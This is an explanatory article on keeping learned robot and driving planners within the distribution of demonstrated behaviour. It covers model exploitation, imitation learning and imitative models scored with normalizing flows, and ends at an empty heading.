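# Keeping learned planners within the distribution of demonstrated behaviour

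## Planners, demonstrations and training data

A learned planner chooses a machine's actions by searching over possible plans, using a model trained on recorded data to predict where each plan leads. Researchers use such planners to control simulated cars, robot arms and walking robots. One model can serve many tasks, because an engineer can write a new objective and the planner will search for a way to meet it. But the model is reliable only in situations like those in its training data, and the search itself doesn't keep the planner in those situations. One remedy is to favour plans that resemble an expert's behaviour in demonstrations, which are recordings of the expert doing the task and of what the expert could observe. Rhinehart, McAllister and Levine (2018) developed this remedy for simulated driving in *Deep Imitative Models for Flexible Inference, Planning, and Control*.

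Keeping a learned planner within the distribution of demonstrated behaviour combines two older techniques, planning with a model and learning by imitation. A car approaching a junction illustrates both.

### The car and its surroundings

*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) defines a system's *state* as a minimal set of variables that, together with all future control inputs, determines how the system evolves. Given a car's current state, how it got there makes no difference. Position, heading and speed may be enough for city driving, but a racing team would also have to include variables for the tyres and engine.

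The controller usually has only an *observation* of the state, such as a camera image, or a satellite fix that gives position but not heading. An *action* is whatever the controller can set at each time step, here a steering angle and an acceleration, which is negative for braking. A *trajectory* is a sequence of states, sometimes with the actions included, and a *plan* is a trajectory that the agent proposes to follow.

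A *reward* is a number attached to each step, for instance a small positive number for each metre of progress and a large negative one for a collision. The usual aim is to maximise the expected total, often with later rewards counting for less. A *policy*, written π(a | s), is a rule for acting that gives the probability of action a in state s. A *dynamics model* predicts the next state from the present state and action, for example where a car will be a moment later given its speed and steering angle. It covers both a clean left turn and a swerve into oncoming traffic, without ranking one above the other.

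### Planning with a learned model

To build a dynamics model, engineers record many transitions (state, action, next state) and adjust the model until its predicted next states lie close to the recorded ones. At the junction, the planner proposes sequences of steering and acceleration commands. It runs each sequence through the model, using each predicted state as the start of the next prediction, and scores the resulting trajectory by its total reward or, with the sign reversed, its cost. The car executes the first action of the best sequence and takes a new observation, and the planner repeats the process.

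Control engineers call this loop *model-predictive control*. It came out of 1970s chemical engineering, where processes were slow enough for the computers of the day to keep up. Robots now run it tens or hundreds of times a second. Gammelli and colleagues explain that discarding most of each plan lets fresh measurements correct the course. Some systems execute the first few actions before replanning. The planner also needs a long enough *horizon*, the number of steps it looks ahead. A car with too short a horizon may start braking for an obstacle when it can no longer stop.

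With fifteen steps and two controls per step, the planner has to choose thirty numbers, far too many to try every combination. One common way to search for a good sequence is the *cross-entropy method*. Cai, Stolzenburg and Obst (2026), in *World-Model Gradient Refinement in CEM*, ran it on two simulated bodies, a walker and a running "cheetah". In their setup, the planner draws 256 random action sequences, taking each number in a sequence from a bell curve with its own mean and spread. The model predicts how well each sequence will perform, and the planner keeps the best 32, the *elite set*. It then resets each bell curve to the mean and spread of that number across the elite set and draws again. After four rounds, or about a thousand imagined trajectories, it returns the best sequence it has found.

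The model's predictions therefore determine which plan is selected and, through the elite set, where the search goes next. Cai and colleagues measured the second effect by using the simulator's true costs to choose the first elite set and the model's predictions in the remaining rounds. The plan finally selected had a lower true cost in all 12 pairings of task and training run. An early misranking can therefore steer the search away from good plans that the model would have scored correctly.

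The alternative is to follow *gradients*. A neural network is differentiable, so a computer can calculate how a small change in each action would change the predicted score. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure. The planner starts with random actions, rolls the model forward to predict the final state, and measures the squared distance between that state and the goal. It then changes every action slightly in the direction that reduces this distance, and repeats from the prediction step. For the car, this means adjusting one imagined path towards the left-hand exit instead of generating hundreds of paths and seeing which come close.

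Neither search method is best in every case. *Parallel Stochastic Gradient-Based Planning for World Models* (2026) notes that sampling is simple and robust but performs worse as the planning horizon and the number of actions grow. Across 52 trained models, Cai and colleagues compared adding short gradient steps to the cross-entropy method with using the same amount of computation to draw more samples. The gradient steps raised the return by an average of 67.8 points on ten models for which an earlier diagnostic had shown large predicted improvements, while the average difference on the other 42 was 0.2 points. The gains were largest for simulated humanoids and dogs, which have the most joints to control. Both methods optimise the outcome the model predicts, so either can choose a plan that scores well only because the prediction is wrong, a failure called *model exploitation*.

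### Learning by imitation

Everything so far assumes a good reward, which is hard to write for driving. It must penalise every kind of bad turn, including cutting the corner, stopping in the junction and creeping across a red light. Demonstrations avoid the need to write one. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) gives the example of how firmly to grasp a wet cup, which is easy to show but awkward to specify. *Behaviour cloning*, the simplest form of imitation learning, trains a policy on pairs of observations and expert actions to predict the action from the observation, just as a network is trained to label photographs.

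Cloning needs no reward and no trial and error on the road, and it can work very well. In *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) got excellent results from plain behaviour cloning on the benchmarks then common in the field. They took this partly as a sign that the benchmarks were too easy to expose the failures roboticists meet in practice.

At a junction, the camera image does not determine whether the driver will turn left, turn right or go straight on, because that depends on where the driver is going. Cloning from more data of the same sort does not remove this difficulty. Codevilla, Müller and colleagues (2017), in *End-to-end Driving via Conditional Imitation Learning*, point out that even a cloned network that had learned to turn and avoid collisions would "wander the streets", and a passenger would have no way to direct it. They recorded a command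 such as "turn right at the next intersection" alongside each demonstration and trained the network on both. At test time a passenger or a navigation system supplies the command.

This works within limits set at training time. A series of left and right turns can take the car to an address it has never visited, but the same network has no input for "stop in that bay" or "keep clear of these potholes", because no such instruction accompanied its training data. A policy that takes a target position as its input is more flexible, and Gammelli and colleagues expect such policies to handle unseen goals better. The policy still has to learn from examples what that input means, and a new form of instruction requires new training, whereas a planner needs only a new scoring rule.

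### Measuring how expert-like something is

Preferring expert-like plans requires a number for "expert-like", and the usual one is a log-density. Take a single quantity, the car's sideways distance x from the centre of its lane. Suppose that the expert's recordings follow a Gaussian, or bell curve, with mean zero and standard deviation σ = 0.2 metres. Its density is

p(x) = exp(−x² / 2σ²) / (σ√(2π)).

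The probability density at the lane centre is 1.99 per metre. A density can exceed 1 because it must be multiplied by a width to give a probability. The chance that the car is within five centimetres of the centre, a band 0.1 metres wide, is about 1.99 × 0.1, or 20 per cent.

The log-density at the centre is 0.69, the natural logarithm of 1.99, and is positive only because the density there exceeds one per metre. At 0.4 metres from the centre the log-density is −1.31, and at one metre it is −11.81. Switching to centimetres lowers all these values by 4.6, to −3.91 at the centre, but leaves the differences between them unchanged. The log-density is 12.5 *nats* higher at the centre than at one metre. A nat is the unit of natural logarithms, and each one is a factor of about 2.72, so the expert's density is some 270,000 times higher at the centre. The gap between two plans' scores in the same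 scene is therefore much more informative than whether either score is above zero.

The density of a whole trajectory is the product of the densities of its steps, each given the steps before it, so its log-density is the sum of their logarithms. Small deviations therefore add up, and forty steps that are each half a nat less likely than the expert's usual choice lower the trajectory's log-density by 20 nats.

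The *likelihood* of something observed or proposed is the density a model assigns to it. Behaviour cloning with a probabilistic policy adjusts the policy to maximise the log-likelihood of the recorded expert actions. If the policy is a Gaussian of fixed width, this amounts to minimising the squared error between predicted and recorded actions, which causes trouble at a fork in the road. If half the drivers steer 30 degrees left and half 30 degrees right, the best-fitting Gaussian peaks at zero, straight ahead, where nobody drove. A density with two peaks avoids this. Rhinehart and colleagues insist on a probabilistic model of the expert because the expert may choose either turn at an intersection.

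One more quantity compares whole distributions. The *KL divergence* (Kullback–Leibler divergence) from p to q is the average, over samples drawn from p, of the log-ratio between the two probabilities:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x) ln [p(x) / q(x)].

Suppose an expert turns left on 80 per cent of approaches and right on 20 per cent, while a planner splits its turns evenly. Then KL(planner‖expert) is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.8) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.2), or 0.22 nats, and KL(expert‖planner) is 0.19. The gap can be much wider. If the planner always turns right, KL(planner‖expert) is ln 5, or 1.61 nats, which is finite because the expert sometimes turns right. KL(expert‖planner) is infinite, because the planner gives zero probability to the expert's left turns. Behaviour cloning minimises KL(expert‖policy), the divergence taken over the expert's samples. *Learning from Observation* (Burnwal, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) relates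 this to maximising the log-likelihood of expert actions. The reverse divergence, KL(planner‖expert), becomes infinite when a planner does something the expert never does.

### Two sources of unfamiliarity

A situation is *in distribution* if it resembles the training data and *out of distribution* otherwise. The car can end up in an out-of-distribution situation for two reasons.

The world may change, for example when snow covers the lane markings, the camera gets scratched or the tyres lose grip. In *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026) sort such changes by which part of the interaction has changed, such as the starting conditions, the way observations arise, the dynamics or the reward. They warn that robustness to one change is no evidence of robustness to another.

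An agent's own choices can also take it outside the demonstrated distribution, even when the environment has not changed. Wibowo and colleagues treat this as a separate problem of data coverage, in which the policy picks actions that the dataset hardly contains. Spencer and colleagues describe a cloned car that has learned from its recordings that a driver who was braking a moment ago is nearly always still braking. One mistaken touch of the brake then leads to more braking, and soon the car is in a situation no demonstrator produced. In the worst case, expected errors grow with the square of the number of steps. At an error rate of one in a thousand over 100 steps, the expected number of errors can reach 10, compared with 0.1 if mistakes did not lead to more mistakes.

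Cloning did well on Spencer's benchmarks, so it is less clear how often the worst case occurs. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) shows that with continuous actions such as steering, errors can grow exponentially with the horizon rather than quadratically, even when the system being controlled is stable. It also finds that expert data with good coverage prevents this. Codevilla's team had done something similar by disturbing the steering during data collection, so that the recordings included drivers recovering from a drift.

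A planner cannot control unfamiliar conditions such as snow, but it could avoid much of the unfamiliarity that its own plans cause if its objective accounted for when a plan was leaving the training data. An ordinary reward does not account for this. According to Rhinehart and colleagues, planning with a learned dynamics model succeeds only if the reward does not lead the model towards observations very different from those in its training. Behaviour cloning starts from what the expert did, but it cannot follow a kind of instruction that was absent from its training. The remaining problem is how an agent can pursue a goal that nobody demonstrated while staying in situations that its data cover.

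## Why a planner that pursues reward leaves its training data

A cloned policy drifts away from its demonstrations through small mistakes. A planner can also leave the data when its search selects an unfamiliar plan, even if the machine then carries out that plan exactly.

The usual explanation has four premises. A learned model is accurate only near its training data, and the reward does not favour familiar plans. A search for the highest predicted value favours plans whose value the model overestimates, and prediction errors grow over the course of a plan. If all four hold, a more intensive search will tend to find less familiar plans with higher predicted reward but lower actual reward. This failure is known as model exploitation, and *RENEW* (2026) calls it the central vulnerability of model-based reinforcement learning, in which an agent uses a learned model of its surroundings to find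 behaviour that earns reward.

### How a search selects errors

Suppose a planner chooses between familiar and unfamiliar plans by taking the one with the highest predicted value. Every familiar plan is really worth 10, and the model's predictions of its value follow a bell curve around 10 with a standard deviation of 1. Every unfamiliar plan is really worth 5, and the predictions follow a bell curve around 5 with a standard deviation of 5. On average, the model is right about both kinds.

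| Candidates of each kind | Best familiar plan looks worth | Best unfamiliar plan looks worth | Chance of choosing a familiar plan | Average true value of the choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 5.0 | 84% | 9.2 |
| 3 | 10.8 | 9.2 | 68% | 8.4 |
| 10 | 11.5 | 12.7 | 37% | 6.8 |
| 100 | 12.5 | 17.5 | under 1% | 5.0 |
| 1,000 | 13.2 | 21.2 | practically 0 | 5.0 |

With three candidates of each kind, the best-looking plan is usually familiar. With 1,000 of each, it is unfamiliar and looks worth about 21 but is actually worth 5. The highest of three draws from a bell curve is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of 1,000 is 3.24 above. A standard deviation is one point for familiar plans and five for unfamiliar ones, so as candidates are added, the apparent value of the best unfamiliar plan rises five times as fast and overtakes that of the best familiar plan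 at about six candidates of each kind. This happens even if the model is unbiased. Decision analysts call it the optimizer's curse, after a 2006 paper by Smith and Winkler. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (Sommer and Schilling, 2026) cites that paper among earlier reports of planners exploiting model errors.

A thousand candidates is an ordinary number. The cross-entropy planner of Cai and colleagues considers about that many for each decision, and the one that Sommer and Schilling ran considers 9,000. Real candidates are not independent, though. Two nearly identical plans share most of their prediction error, so a thousand real candidates offer fewer chances of a large error than a thousand independent draws. However, the cross-entropy method draws new candidates around those it has already ranked highest, including the overrated ones. Cai and colleagues found that by the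 final round, their models put two candidates in the same order as the simulator 50.3 per cent of the time for the walker and 52.3 per cent for the cheetah, where chance would give 50.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) turns the idea into a definition. Write J(π) for the expected total reward of policy π under the true dynamics and Ĵ(π) for the same total under the learned model. The model is exploitable if some pair of policies satisfies

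J(π) > J(π′) and Ĵ(π′) > Ĵ(π),

so that the model ranks the worse policy higher. The paper proves that such a pair exists for every learned model that does not rank all policies exactly as reality does, leaving aside models under which every policy scores the same. The proof assumes finitely many states and actions, and policies whose probabilities can vary continuously. It also holds among nearly optimal policies, so discarding the bad ones does not help. But a misranked pair may differ by a trivial amount, and the theorem does not show that a search will find it. The table above supplies a reason to expect that a search often will.

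### A chemical reactor and a running cheetah

Machine-learning researchers were writing about "model bias" and "compounding error", ideas from control theory, in the early 2010s, and the term "model exploitation" became established after 2018. *Regularizing Trajectory Optimization with Denoising Autoencoders* (Boney, Di Palo and colleagues, 2019) gave an early and vivid demonstration of the problem on a simulated chemical reactor.

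The task was to raise the output of the three-valve reactor from 100 to 130 kilomoles an hour while keeping the pressure below a shutdown limit of 3,000 kilopascals. Boney and colleagues trained a neural network on about half a million steps of operation under a conventional, hand-designed controller, then used 10,000 gradient steps to optimise a 30-hour plan. The objective measured the distance from target values for output, pressure and gas composition, and did not reward operating the valves as the controller had. The resulting plan moved the valves abruptly. When the team ran it in the simulator, the plant departed from its predicted course and the pressure exceeded the limit.

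Their remedy was to subtract a penalty for unfamiliar trajectories. They added random noise to recorded stretches of operation and trained a second network, a *denoising autoencoder*, to restore the originals. The planner then maximised

G − α Σ ‖g(x) − x‖²,

where G is the predicted total reward, x is a short window of the plan, g(x) is the network's restored version of it, and α sets the weight of the penalty. The sum runs over all windows in the plan.

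The penalty works because of a result about the best possible denoiser. For bell-shaped noise with standard deviation σ, it is

g(x) = x + σ² ∇ log p(x),

where p is the density of the noisy data and ∇ log p points in the direction in which the log-density rises fastest. The network's correction therefore points back towards the data. Take a driver whose sideways position in the lane has a standard deviation of 0.2 metres, and add noise of 0.1 metres. The best denoiser moves any position a fifth of the way back to the centre. A car one metre out moves to 0.8 metres and receives a penalty of 0.04, while a car 0.4 metres out receives 0.0064.

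The denoiser's penalty can be zero for a plan unlike any in the training data. Suppose drivers at a fork turn left and right equally often. Halfway between the two turns, the denoiser's pulls toward each cancel, so a plan to drive there gets no penalty even though nobody did. Boney and colleagues argued that a search would not exploit the denoiser's inaccuracies, but this problem can arise even with a perfect denoiser.

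With the penalty, the reactor reached its targets in about ten hours, much sooner than under the hand-designed controller, and its actual course stayed close to the prediction.

Boney and colleagues also tested the Half-Cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner with six joints that earns reward for forward speed. They ran the cross-entropy method and gradient planning with and without the penalty, using three sets of models, each trained for 300 episodes. The cross-entropy method averaged a return of 10,955 without the penalty and 12,967 with it. Gradient planning without the penalty drove the simulator into unstable states and produced no score, but with the penalty it averaged 12,796. Scores varied by roughly 3,000 within each condition, so the gain for the cross-entropy method is uncertain, but the penalty clearly made gradient planning work. The models were ensembles, several networks whose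 disagreement indicates uncertainty, so an ensemble alone had not prevented gradient planning's failure.

On Cartpole, where the task is to swing up a pole on a moving cart, the model was good after a few episodes, the search stayed within the data, and the penalty made no noticeable difference. Boney and colleagues link exploitation mainly to the number of controls. The length of the plan probably matters too, since the reactor has only three valves but its 300-step plan contains 900 numbers, compared with 180 for Half-Cheetah and 25 for Cartpole.

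When the agent had to gather its own data as it learned, the penalised Half-Cheetah improved very quickly but stopped improving after about ten episodes, below the level the unpenalised method eventually reached. Adding random noise to the actions improved later performance, which suggests that the penalty had discouraged useful exploration. The measure of familiarity had to suit the data. When the team replaced the denoiser with a single bell curve fitted to all recorded states and actions, the search repeatedly ended in poor plans.

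### Retraining on the planner's own trajectories

If planners fail because they enter states missing from the data, then recording what happens in those states and retraining the model should help. Agrawal and colleagues tested this with a *world model*, a dynamics model that works from images. A fixed network turns each image into a list of numbers, the *latent state*. The model predicts latent states, and the planner measures how far they are from the goal's latent state.

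They measured exploitation with a quantity they call the model–simulator gap,

Δ = L_env − L_model,

where L_model is the distance to the goal that the model predicts for a plan, and L_env is the distance that remains after the simulator executes it. A large positive gap means that the plan looked better than it was. On 50 unseen maze problems, gradient planning steadily reduced the predicted distance while the real distance failed to fall. The cross-entropy method, using the same model and the same objective, produced practically no gap.

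In the block-pushing task, the goals came from recorded expert trajectories, 25 steps after the start, so the destinations were familiar. Gradient planning still did worse than the cross-entropy method. The problem therefore lay in the route the search chose, which the objective did not constrain.

Agrawal and colleagues proposed two explanations and devised a fix for each. Gradient steps might carry the model into latent states outside its training data, or the predicted cost might vary too jaggedly with the actions for its gradients to be useful.

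For the first, they planned with gradients, executed the plans in the simulator, recorded the states that actually followed, and retrained the model on these corrected trajectories. For the second, they used *adversarial training*. This takes a recorded transition (z, a, z′), where z and z′ are successive latent states, and finds small changes to z and a that increase the model's error as much as possible. It then trains the model to predict the recorded z′ regardless:

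minimise over the model f, on average, the maximum over small δ of ‖f(z + δ_z, a + δ_a) − z′‖².

The model learns not to react sharply to small changes in its input. Adversarial training needs no simulator.

| Task | Gradient planning, original model | After retraining on the planner's trajectories | After adversarial training | Cross-entropy method, original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a T-shaped block | 76 | 76 | 92 | 92 |
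| Point maze | 68 | 88 | 98 | 92 |
| Two rooms joined by a door | 80 | 80 | 96 | 82 |
| Reaching with a two-joint arm | 42 | not tested | 76 | 66 |

The standard deviations range from about 3 to 12 points, so the smaller differences mean little. Gradient planning with the adversarially trained model also took less than a tenth as long as the cross-entropy method. On two other tasks, arranging a rope and pushing loose particles, gradient planning with adversarial training performed as well as the cross-entropy method or nearly as well.

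Retraining on the planner's own trajectories made no difference on two of the three tasks where it was tested. In the maze it raised success by 20 points but did not shrink the gap. In plots of the predicted cost for the block-pushing task, adversarial training smoothed the surface and removed many local minima, while retraining hardly changed it, which may explain why the two fixes differ. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that missing data is not necessarily the cause of the gap, and that more data and computation alone will not make gradient planning work. The comparison was not perfectly even, because adversarial training used 2,000 maze trajectories and retraining only 500.

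A planner that searches along gradients needs a model with accurate slopes as well as accurate values. Suppose a model's prediction differs from the truth by 0.01 × sin(1,000a), where a is an action. The error never exceeds 0.01, so most accuracy tests would miss it, but the slope can be wrong by 10. A model can therefore be accurate throughout its data and still misdirect a gradient search. *Learning from World Feedback* (2026) reports a related mismatch between prediction accuracy and reward. Increasing the training data from 25 to 400 episodes cut one model's mean squared prediction error by a factor of 3.4, but the reward its planner earned did not change by a statistically significant amount.

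Collecting the planner's failures and retraining on them can help. Sommer and Schilling trained a network to improve plans by following a world model's predictions, and found that the model wrongly predicted that a cube would attach to a robot arm even when the gripper missed it. The planner exploited this error even though the method limits actions to within 2.5 standard deviations of the demonstrated ones, so keeping actions close to the demonstrations does not guarantee familiar outcomes. Sommer and Schilling ran the planner, mixed the new recordings in equal parts with the expert data, and retrained both the model and the planner. Success rose from 92.7 to 95.0 per cent with one world model and from 85.3 to 93.3 per cent with another. False grasps became much rarer in the first model.

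The two studies used different planners and tasks, so their results do not contradict each other. One plausible reading is that new data can correct a specific wrong prediction, such as one about what happens after a missed grasp, but may not smooth a jagged cost surface.

The planner's search method also matters. In Agrawal's version of the cross-entropy method, the planner returns the average of the elite set instead of the single sequence that scores best, which may cancel some of the errors that selection favours. Cai and colleagues took only two short gradient steps at a time, starting from plans that sampling had already ranked highly. These steps improved the predicted cost on 51 of 52 models and, on average, did little harm to returns.

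### Errors along the plan

Because each prediction starts from the one before, an early error affects everything after it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* calculates how much damage this can do. Suppose that each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, and that each later step counts for a fraction γ of the one before. The *effective horizon* is H = 1/(1 − γ), which is also the largest possible total reward. Let δ be the model's largest error in the probability of any set of next states, over all states and actions. Rearranging the paper's result gives a threshold

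ε = δH(H − 1) / (1 + δ(H − 1)).

If one policy's total reward is more than ε above another's under the model, it cannot be more than ε below it under the true dynamics. With δ = 0.001 and a horizon of 10, ε is 0.09, or about 1 per cent of the largest possible total. With a horizon of 100, it is 9, or 9 per cent. While δ is small, a horizon ten times longer increases the possible damage about a hundredfold.

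Because δ is the model's largest error, a bad prediction for one action that nobody recorded can make it large, even if the model is excellent on average over its data. If δ is close to 1, the threshold at a horizon of 10 is close to 9 out of 10, which gives no protection. A planner that stays near its data would face only the errors there, which are usually much smaller.

Short plans and frequent replanning can keep the problem small. *Dream-MPC* (2026) found little difference between predicted and actual returns for a gradient planner on Acrobot, a two-link pendulum that has to swing upright. The paper suggests that the short horizon and replanning at every step probably explain this. But they are not always enough. Agrawal's planner looked only five actions ahead in the simulated tasks and replanned after each action, and gradient planning with the original model still did worse than the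 cross-entropy method.

### Failures that remain with a perfect model

Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, object that researchers have blamed model error for failures with another cause. They studied methods that train a policy inside a learned model instead of searching for a new plan at every step. These methods also learn a *value function* Q(s, a), an estimate of the total future reward after taking action a in state s. Because long predictions go wrong, the methods generate only short ones, k steps from a recorded state. They then adjust the estimates by the rule

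Q(s, a) ← r + γQ(s′, a′),

where r is the reward, s′ the next state and a′ the policy's action there.

Sims and colleagues call states *edge-of-reach* if they are reachable in k steps but never in fewer. These states appear in the update rule only as s′, so other estimates depend on their values, but nothing corrects those values. If one of them is too high, the policy moves towards that state and the error spreads to other estimates.

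To separate this problem from model error, researchers replaced the learned dynamics with the simulator's true dynamics and changed nothing else. On three datasets for a simulated walker, a leading method's scores fell from 88–115 to below 8, on a scale where 100 is roughly expert performance. Its scores hardly changed on two of three Half-Cheetah datasets. In a simple two-dimensional world, the problem was solved completely by supplying correct values for only the edge-of-reach states, which were 0.4 per cent of the states in training. A practical remedy is to take the lowest of several value estimates. With true dynamics, this scored 101 on one walker dataset, compared with 7 for the leading method.

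This weakens one common argument for the premises. Many methods subtract a penalty from the reward where the dynamics model is uncertain, and their inventors took the improvement as proof that model error had been the problem. Sims and colleagues found that such penalties also tend to be high at edge-of-reach states, so a penalty's success does not by itself show that the model was wrong.

The objection does not apply to the reactor or the maze, because neither planner used a learned value function. Boney's planner added up predicted rewards to the end of the plan and ignored everything after it, and Agrawal's measured the distance to a goal. Both studies also compared predictions directly with the simulator. The objection could apply to planners that add a learned value for the last state of a plan, as those of Cai and colleagues do. Sims and colleagues themselves treat dynamics error as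 a separate problem, and note that the models for their benchmark were already highly accurate.

A planner can also fail because it measures distance badly. Sommer and Schilling prove that two world models can both predict perfectly but differ in which of two goals is closer in latent space, because stretching the latent coordinates changes distances without changing predictions. In a task with two rooms, a point just behind the wall can be close in latent space even though the route to it goes through a distant door. Replacing latent distance with a learned estimate of travel time raised the cross-entropy method's success on distant goals from 13 to 73 per cent with one world model but did not help with another.

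### Possible plans and desirable plans

A plan can also be bad when the model and the search both work as intended. Suppose the car at the junction can cut the corner through an empty oncoming lane. The model correctly predicts that the car will reach its exit a second sooner and hit nothing. A reward that counts progress and collisions ranks this plan above a proper turn. The car then carries out the plan exactly as predicted, so the model–simulator gap is zero.

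Rhinehart and colleagues distinguish possible behaviour from desirable behaviour. A dynamics model learns only what is possible, so the reward alone has to rule out undesirable behaviour such as cutting a corner.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* precisely distinguishes model exploitation from *reward hacking*, in which the written and intended rewards rank two policies in opposite orders. It proves that one can redescribe any case of model exploitation as reward hacking, but that the converse is false. For example, if in every state the written reward favours one action and the designer wanted another, every dynamics model produces the same ranking of policies, so a better model would not correct it.

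Running a plan usually shows which failure has occurred. If the outcome differs from the prediction, the model was wrong. If the outcome matches the prediction and people still object to it, the reward left something out. Both failures can occur in the same plan.

Staying close to recorded behaviour reduces model error regardless of who produced the recordings. Boney's Half-Cheetah learned from its own earlier attempts, including clumsy ones, and the penalty kept new plans close to those attempts. The planner still needed the reward to tell good behaviour from bad. Recordings of careful drivers can do more, because they rarely include corner-cutting. A preference for likely trajectories then discourages corner-cutting even when the model predicts its outcome perfectly. With recordings of impatient drivers, the same preference would not discourage it, because the manoeuvre would be familiar.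 Rhinehart and colleagues therefore fit their density to an expert's trajectories rather than to everything a car can do.

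## Scoring a plan by how likely an expert is to produce it

An *imitative model* takes a scene φ and a trajectory s and returns q(s | φ), the probability density of an expert producing that trajectory in that scene. Rhinehart and colleagues' planner adds a second score for how well the trajectory meets a goal set at test time, then looks for the trajectory with the highest total. The model learns from demonstrations without goals, so a new kind of goal requires no retraining.

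In the final version of their driving system, a trajectory is a list of 40 positions on the ground, covering the next four seconds. Speed is not listed separately because it follows from the spacing of the positions, so a car waiting at a red light is represented by 40 nearly identical positions. The scene consists of the car's recent positions, the state of the traffic lights and a map from lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. The map divides a square 100 metres across into half-metre cells and counts the laser returns above and below ground level in each.

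### A density built one step at a time

Forty positions in two dimensions make 80 numbers. Their joint density is again a product with one factor per time step:

q(s | φ) = q(s₁ | φ) × q(s₂ | s₁, φ) × … × q(s_T | s₁, …, s_{T−1}, φ).

Each factor is a two-dimensional bell curve for the next position. A neural network sets its centre and spread from the scene and the positions so far. The centre is

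μ_t = s_{t−1} + (s_{t−1} − s_{t−2}) + m_t.

The first two terms continue the car's current motion for one more step. The network supplies only the correction m_t, which works like an acceleration and can turn the car at a corner or slow it behind a queue.

A chain of bell curves can have several peaks, even though each curve has only one. Suppose the car is equally likely to drift slightly left or slightly right on the first step, and the network then centres later steps much further to the same side. The paths will form two groups with almost nothing between them. Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020), in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, considered more flexible densities for each step but found that bell curves were enough.

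Training maximises the average of log q(s | φ) over the demonstrations, as behaviour cloning does for single actions. The network has to learn the right spread as well as the right centre, because a standard deviation that is too small or too large lowers the log-density. In one dimension, when a prediction misses by 0.3 metres, the log-density is −3.1 if the network's standard deviation was 0.1 metres, −0.2 if it was 0.3 metres and −1.0 if it was 1 metre.

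Maximum likelihood training only weakly discourages a model from giving probability to bad paths, because it measures the density only at trajectories the expert drove. Suppose a model moves 10 per cent of its probability onto paths that hit a wall. The density of every good path falls by a tenth, which lowers the log-likelihood by only 0.11 nats per demonstration. If the wall paths are spread over as large a region as the good ones, their log density is only 2.2 nats lower than that of the good paths.

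*R2P2* (Rhinehart, Kitani and Vernaza, 2018), the forecasting paper from which the imitative model takes its network, dealt with this by adding a second training term. The term penalises paths sampled from the model that are improbable under a rough, separately fitted cost map. The first version of the imitative-model paper uses both terms, while Filos and colleagues trained by maximum likelihood alone.

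### Turning noise into a trajectory

The same network can generate trajectories. It draws a pair of random numbers z_t for each step from a standard bell curve, with mean zero and standard deviation one, and computes

s_t = μ_t + σ_t z_t,

where σ_t is a 2 × 2 matrix that stretches and turns the noise. Doing this for all 40 steps defines a function f from noise to trajectories. A model that reshapes simple noise with an invertible function is a *normalizing flow*. To run it backwards, one computes

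z_t = σ_t⁻¹ (s_t − μ_t),

which recovers the only noise that could have produced a given trajectory. This requires σ_t to be invertible. If it were zero, all noise would lead to the same path and no other path could receive a score. Rhinehart, Kitani and Vernaza build σ_t with a matrix exponential, which guarantees an inverse.

The density of the noise is easy to compute, but f squeezes some regions and stretches others, and squeezing a region packs its probability more tightly. The *change-of-variables formula* corrects for this:

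q(s | φ) = q₀(z) / |det J_f(z)|, with z = f⁻¹(s).

Here q₀ is the density of the noise and J_f is the Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives of f. The absolute value of its determinant is the factor by which f changes volumes near z. In one dimension with σ = 0.2 metres, this factor is 0.2. The standard bell curve peaks at 0.399, so the density at the centre of the lane is 0.399 / 0.2 ≈ 1.99 per metre, as found earlier.

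A determinant of an 80 × 80 matrix would usually take some work. In this model, later noise cannot affect earlier positions, so the matrix is triangular in 2 × 2 blocks and its determinant is the product of the determinants of the σ_t. The whole score is therefore a simple sum over steps:

log q(s | φ) = −Σ [½‖z_t‖² + ln |det σ_t| + ln 2π].

The first term grows as the path departs from the network's predictions, and the second reflects how uncertain those predictions were. A computer can evaluate the sum for any path, including one the model would almost never generate. The result is exact only for the model, which is itself an estimate of the expert.

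Many generative models other than normalizing flows have no tractable likelihood. *Normalizing Flows are Capable Models for Bi-manual Visuomotor Policy* (Li, Kristoffersson Lind and colleagues, 2025) uses a flow for a two-armed robot partly because diffusion models, which produce actions by removing noise in many small steps, lack a tractable likelihood.

Scores near 100 nats are ordinary for this system, although they can look large. Over about 8,000 rounds of planning in the driving simulator, the log-density of the chosen plans averaged about 104 nats. A plan that followed the network's predictions exactly would score about that much if every step had a standard deviation of 11 centimetres in both directions, because each of the 40 steps would contribute about 2.6 nats.

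### Adding a goal with Bayes' rule

Sampling from q gives a car that drives like the expert but has no destination. Let G stand for meeting the goal. Bayes' rule gives the density of a trajectory, given the scene and given that the expert meets the goal:

p(s | G, φ) = q(s | φ) p(G | s, φ) / p(G | φ).

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log p(s | G, φ) = log q(s | φ) + log p(G | s, φ) − log p(G | φ).

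The first term on the right is the *imitation prior*, the log-likelihood of the plan under the imitative model. The second is the *goal likelihood*, which measures how well the plan meets the goal. The third concerns how likely an expert in this scene would be to meet the goal by any route. Because it averages over all trajectories, it is the same number for every plan under consideration and cannot change their order. The planner can drop it and maximise

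L(s) = log q(s | φ) + log p(G | s, φ).

Leaving out the third term saves a great deal of computation, because calculating it would require integrating over every possible trajectory. Statisticians call the trajectory with the highest L the *maximum a posteriori* estimate.

The dropped term varies between goals, which matters when a planner compares plans for different waypoints. An expert rarely leaves the road, so p(G | φ) is tiny for a waypoint in a ditch. Dividing by it would cancel much of the penalty that a plan to drive into the ditch should receive. In one form of the method, Rhinehart and colleagues plan to each waypoint separately and compare the values of L directly, which favours waypoints that an expert would plausibly reach.

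### Ways of stating a goal

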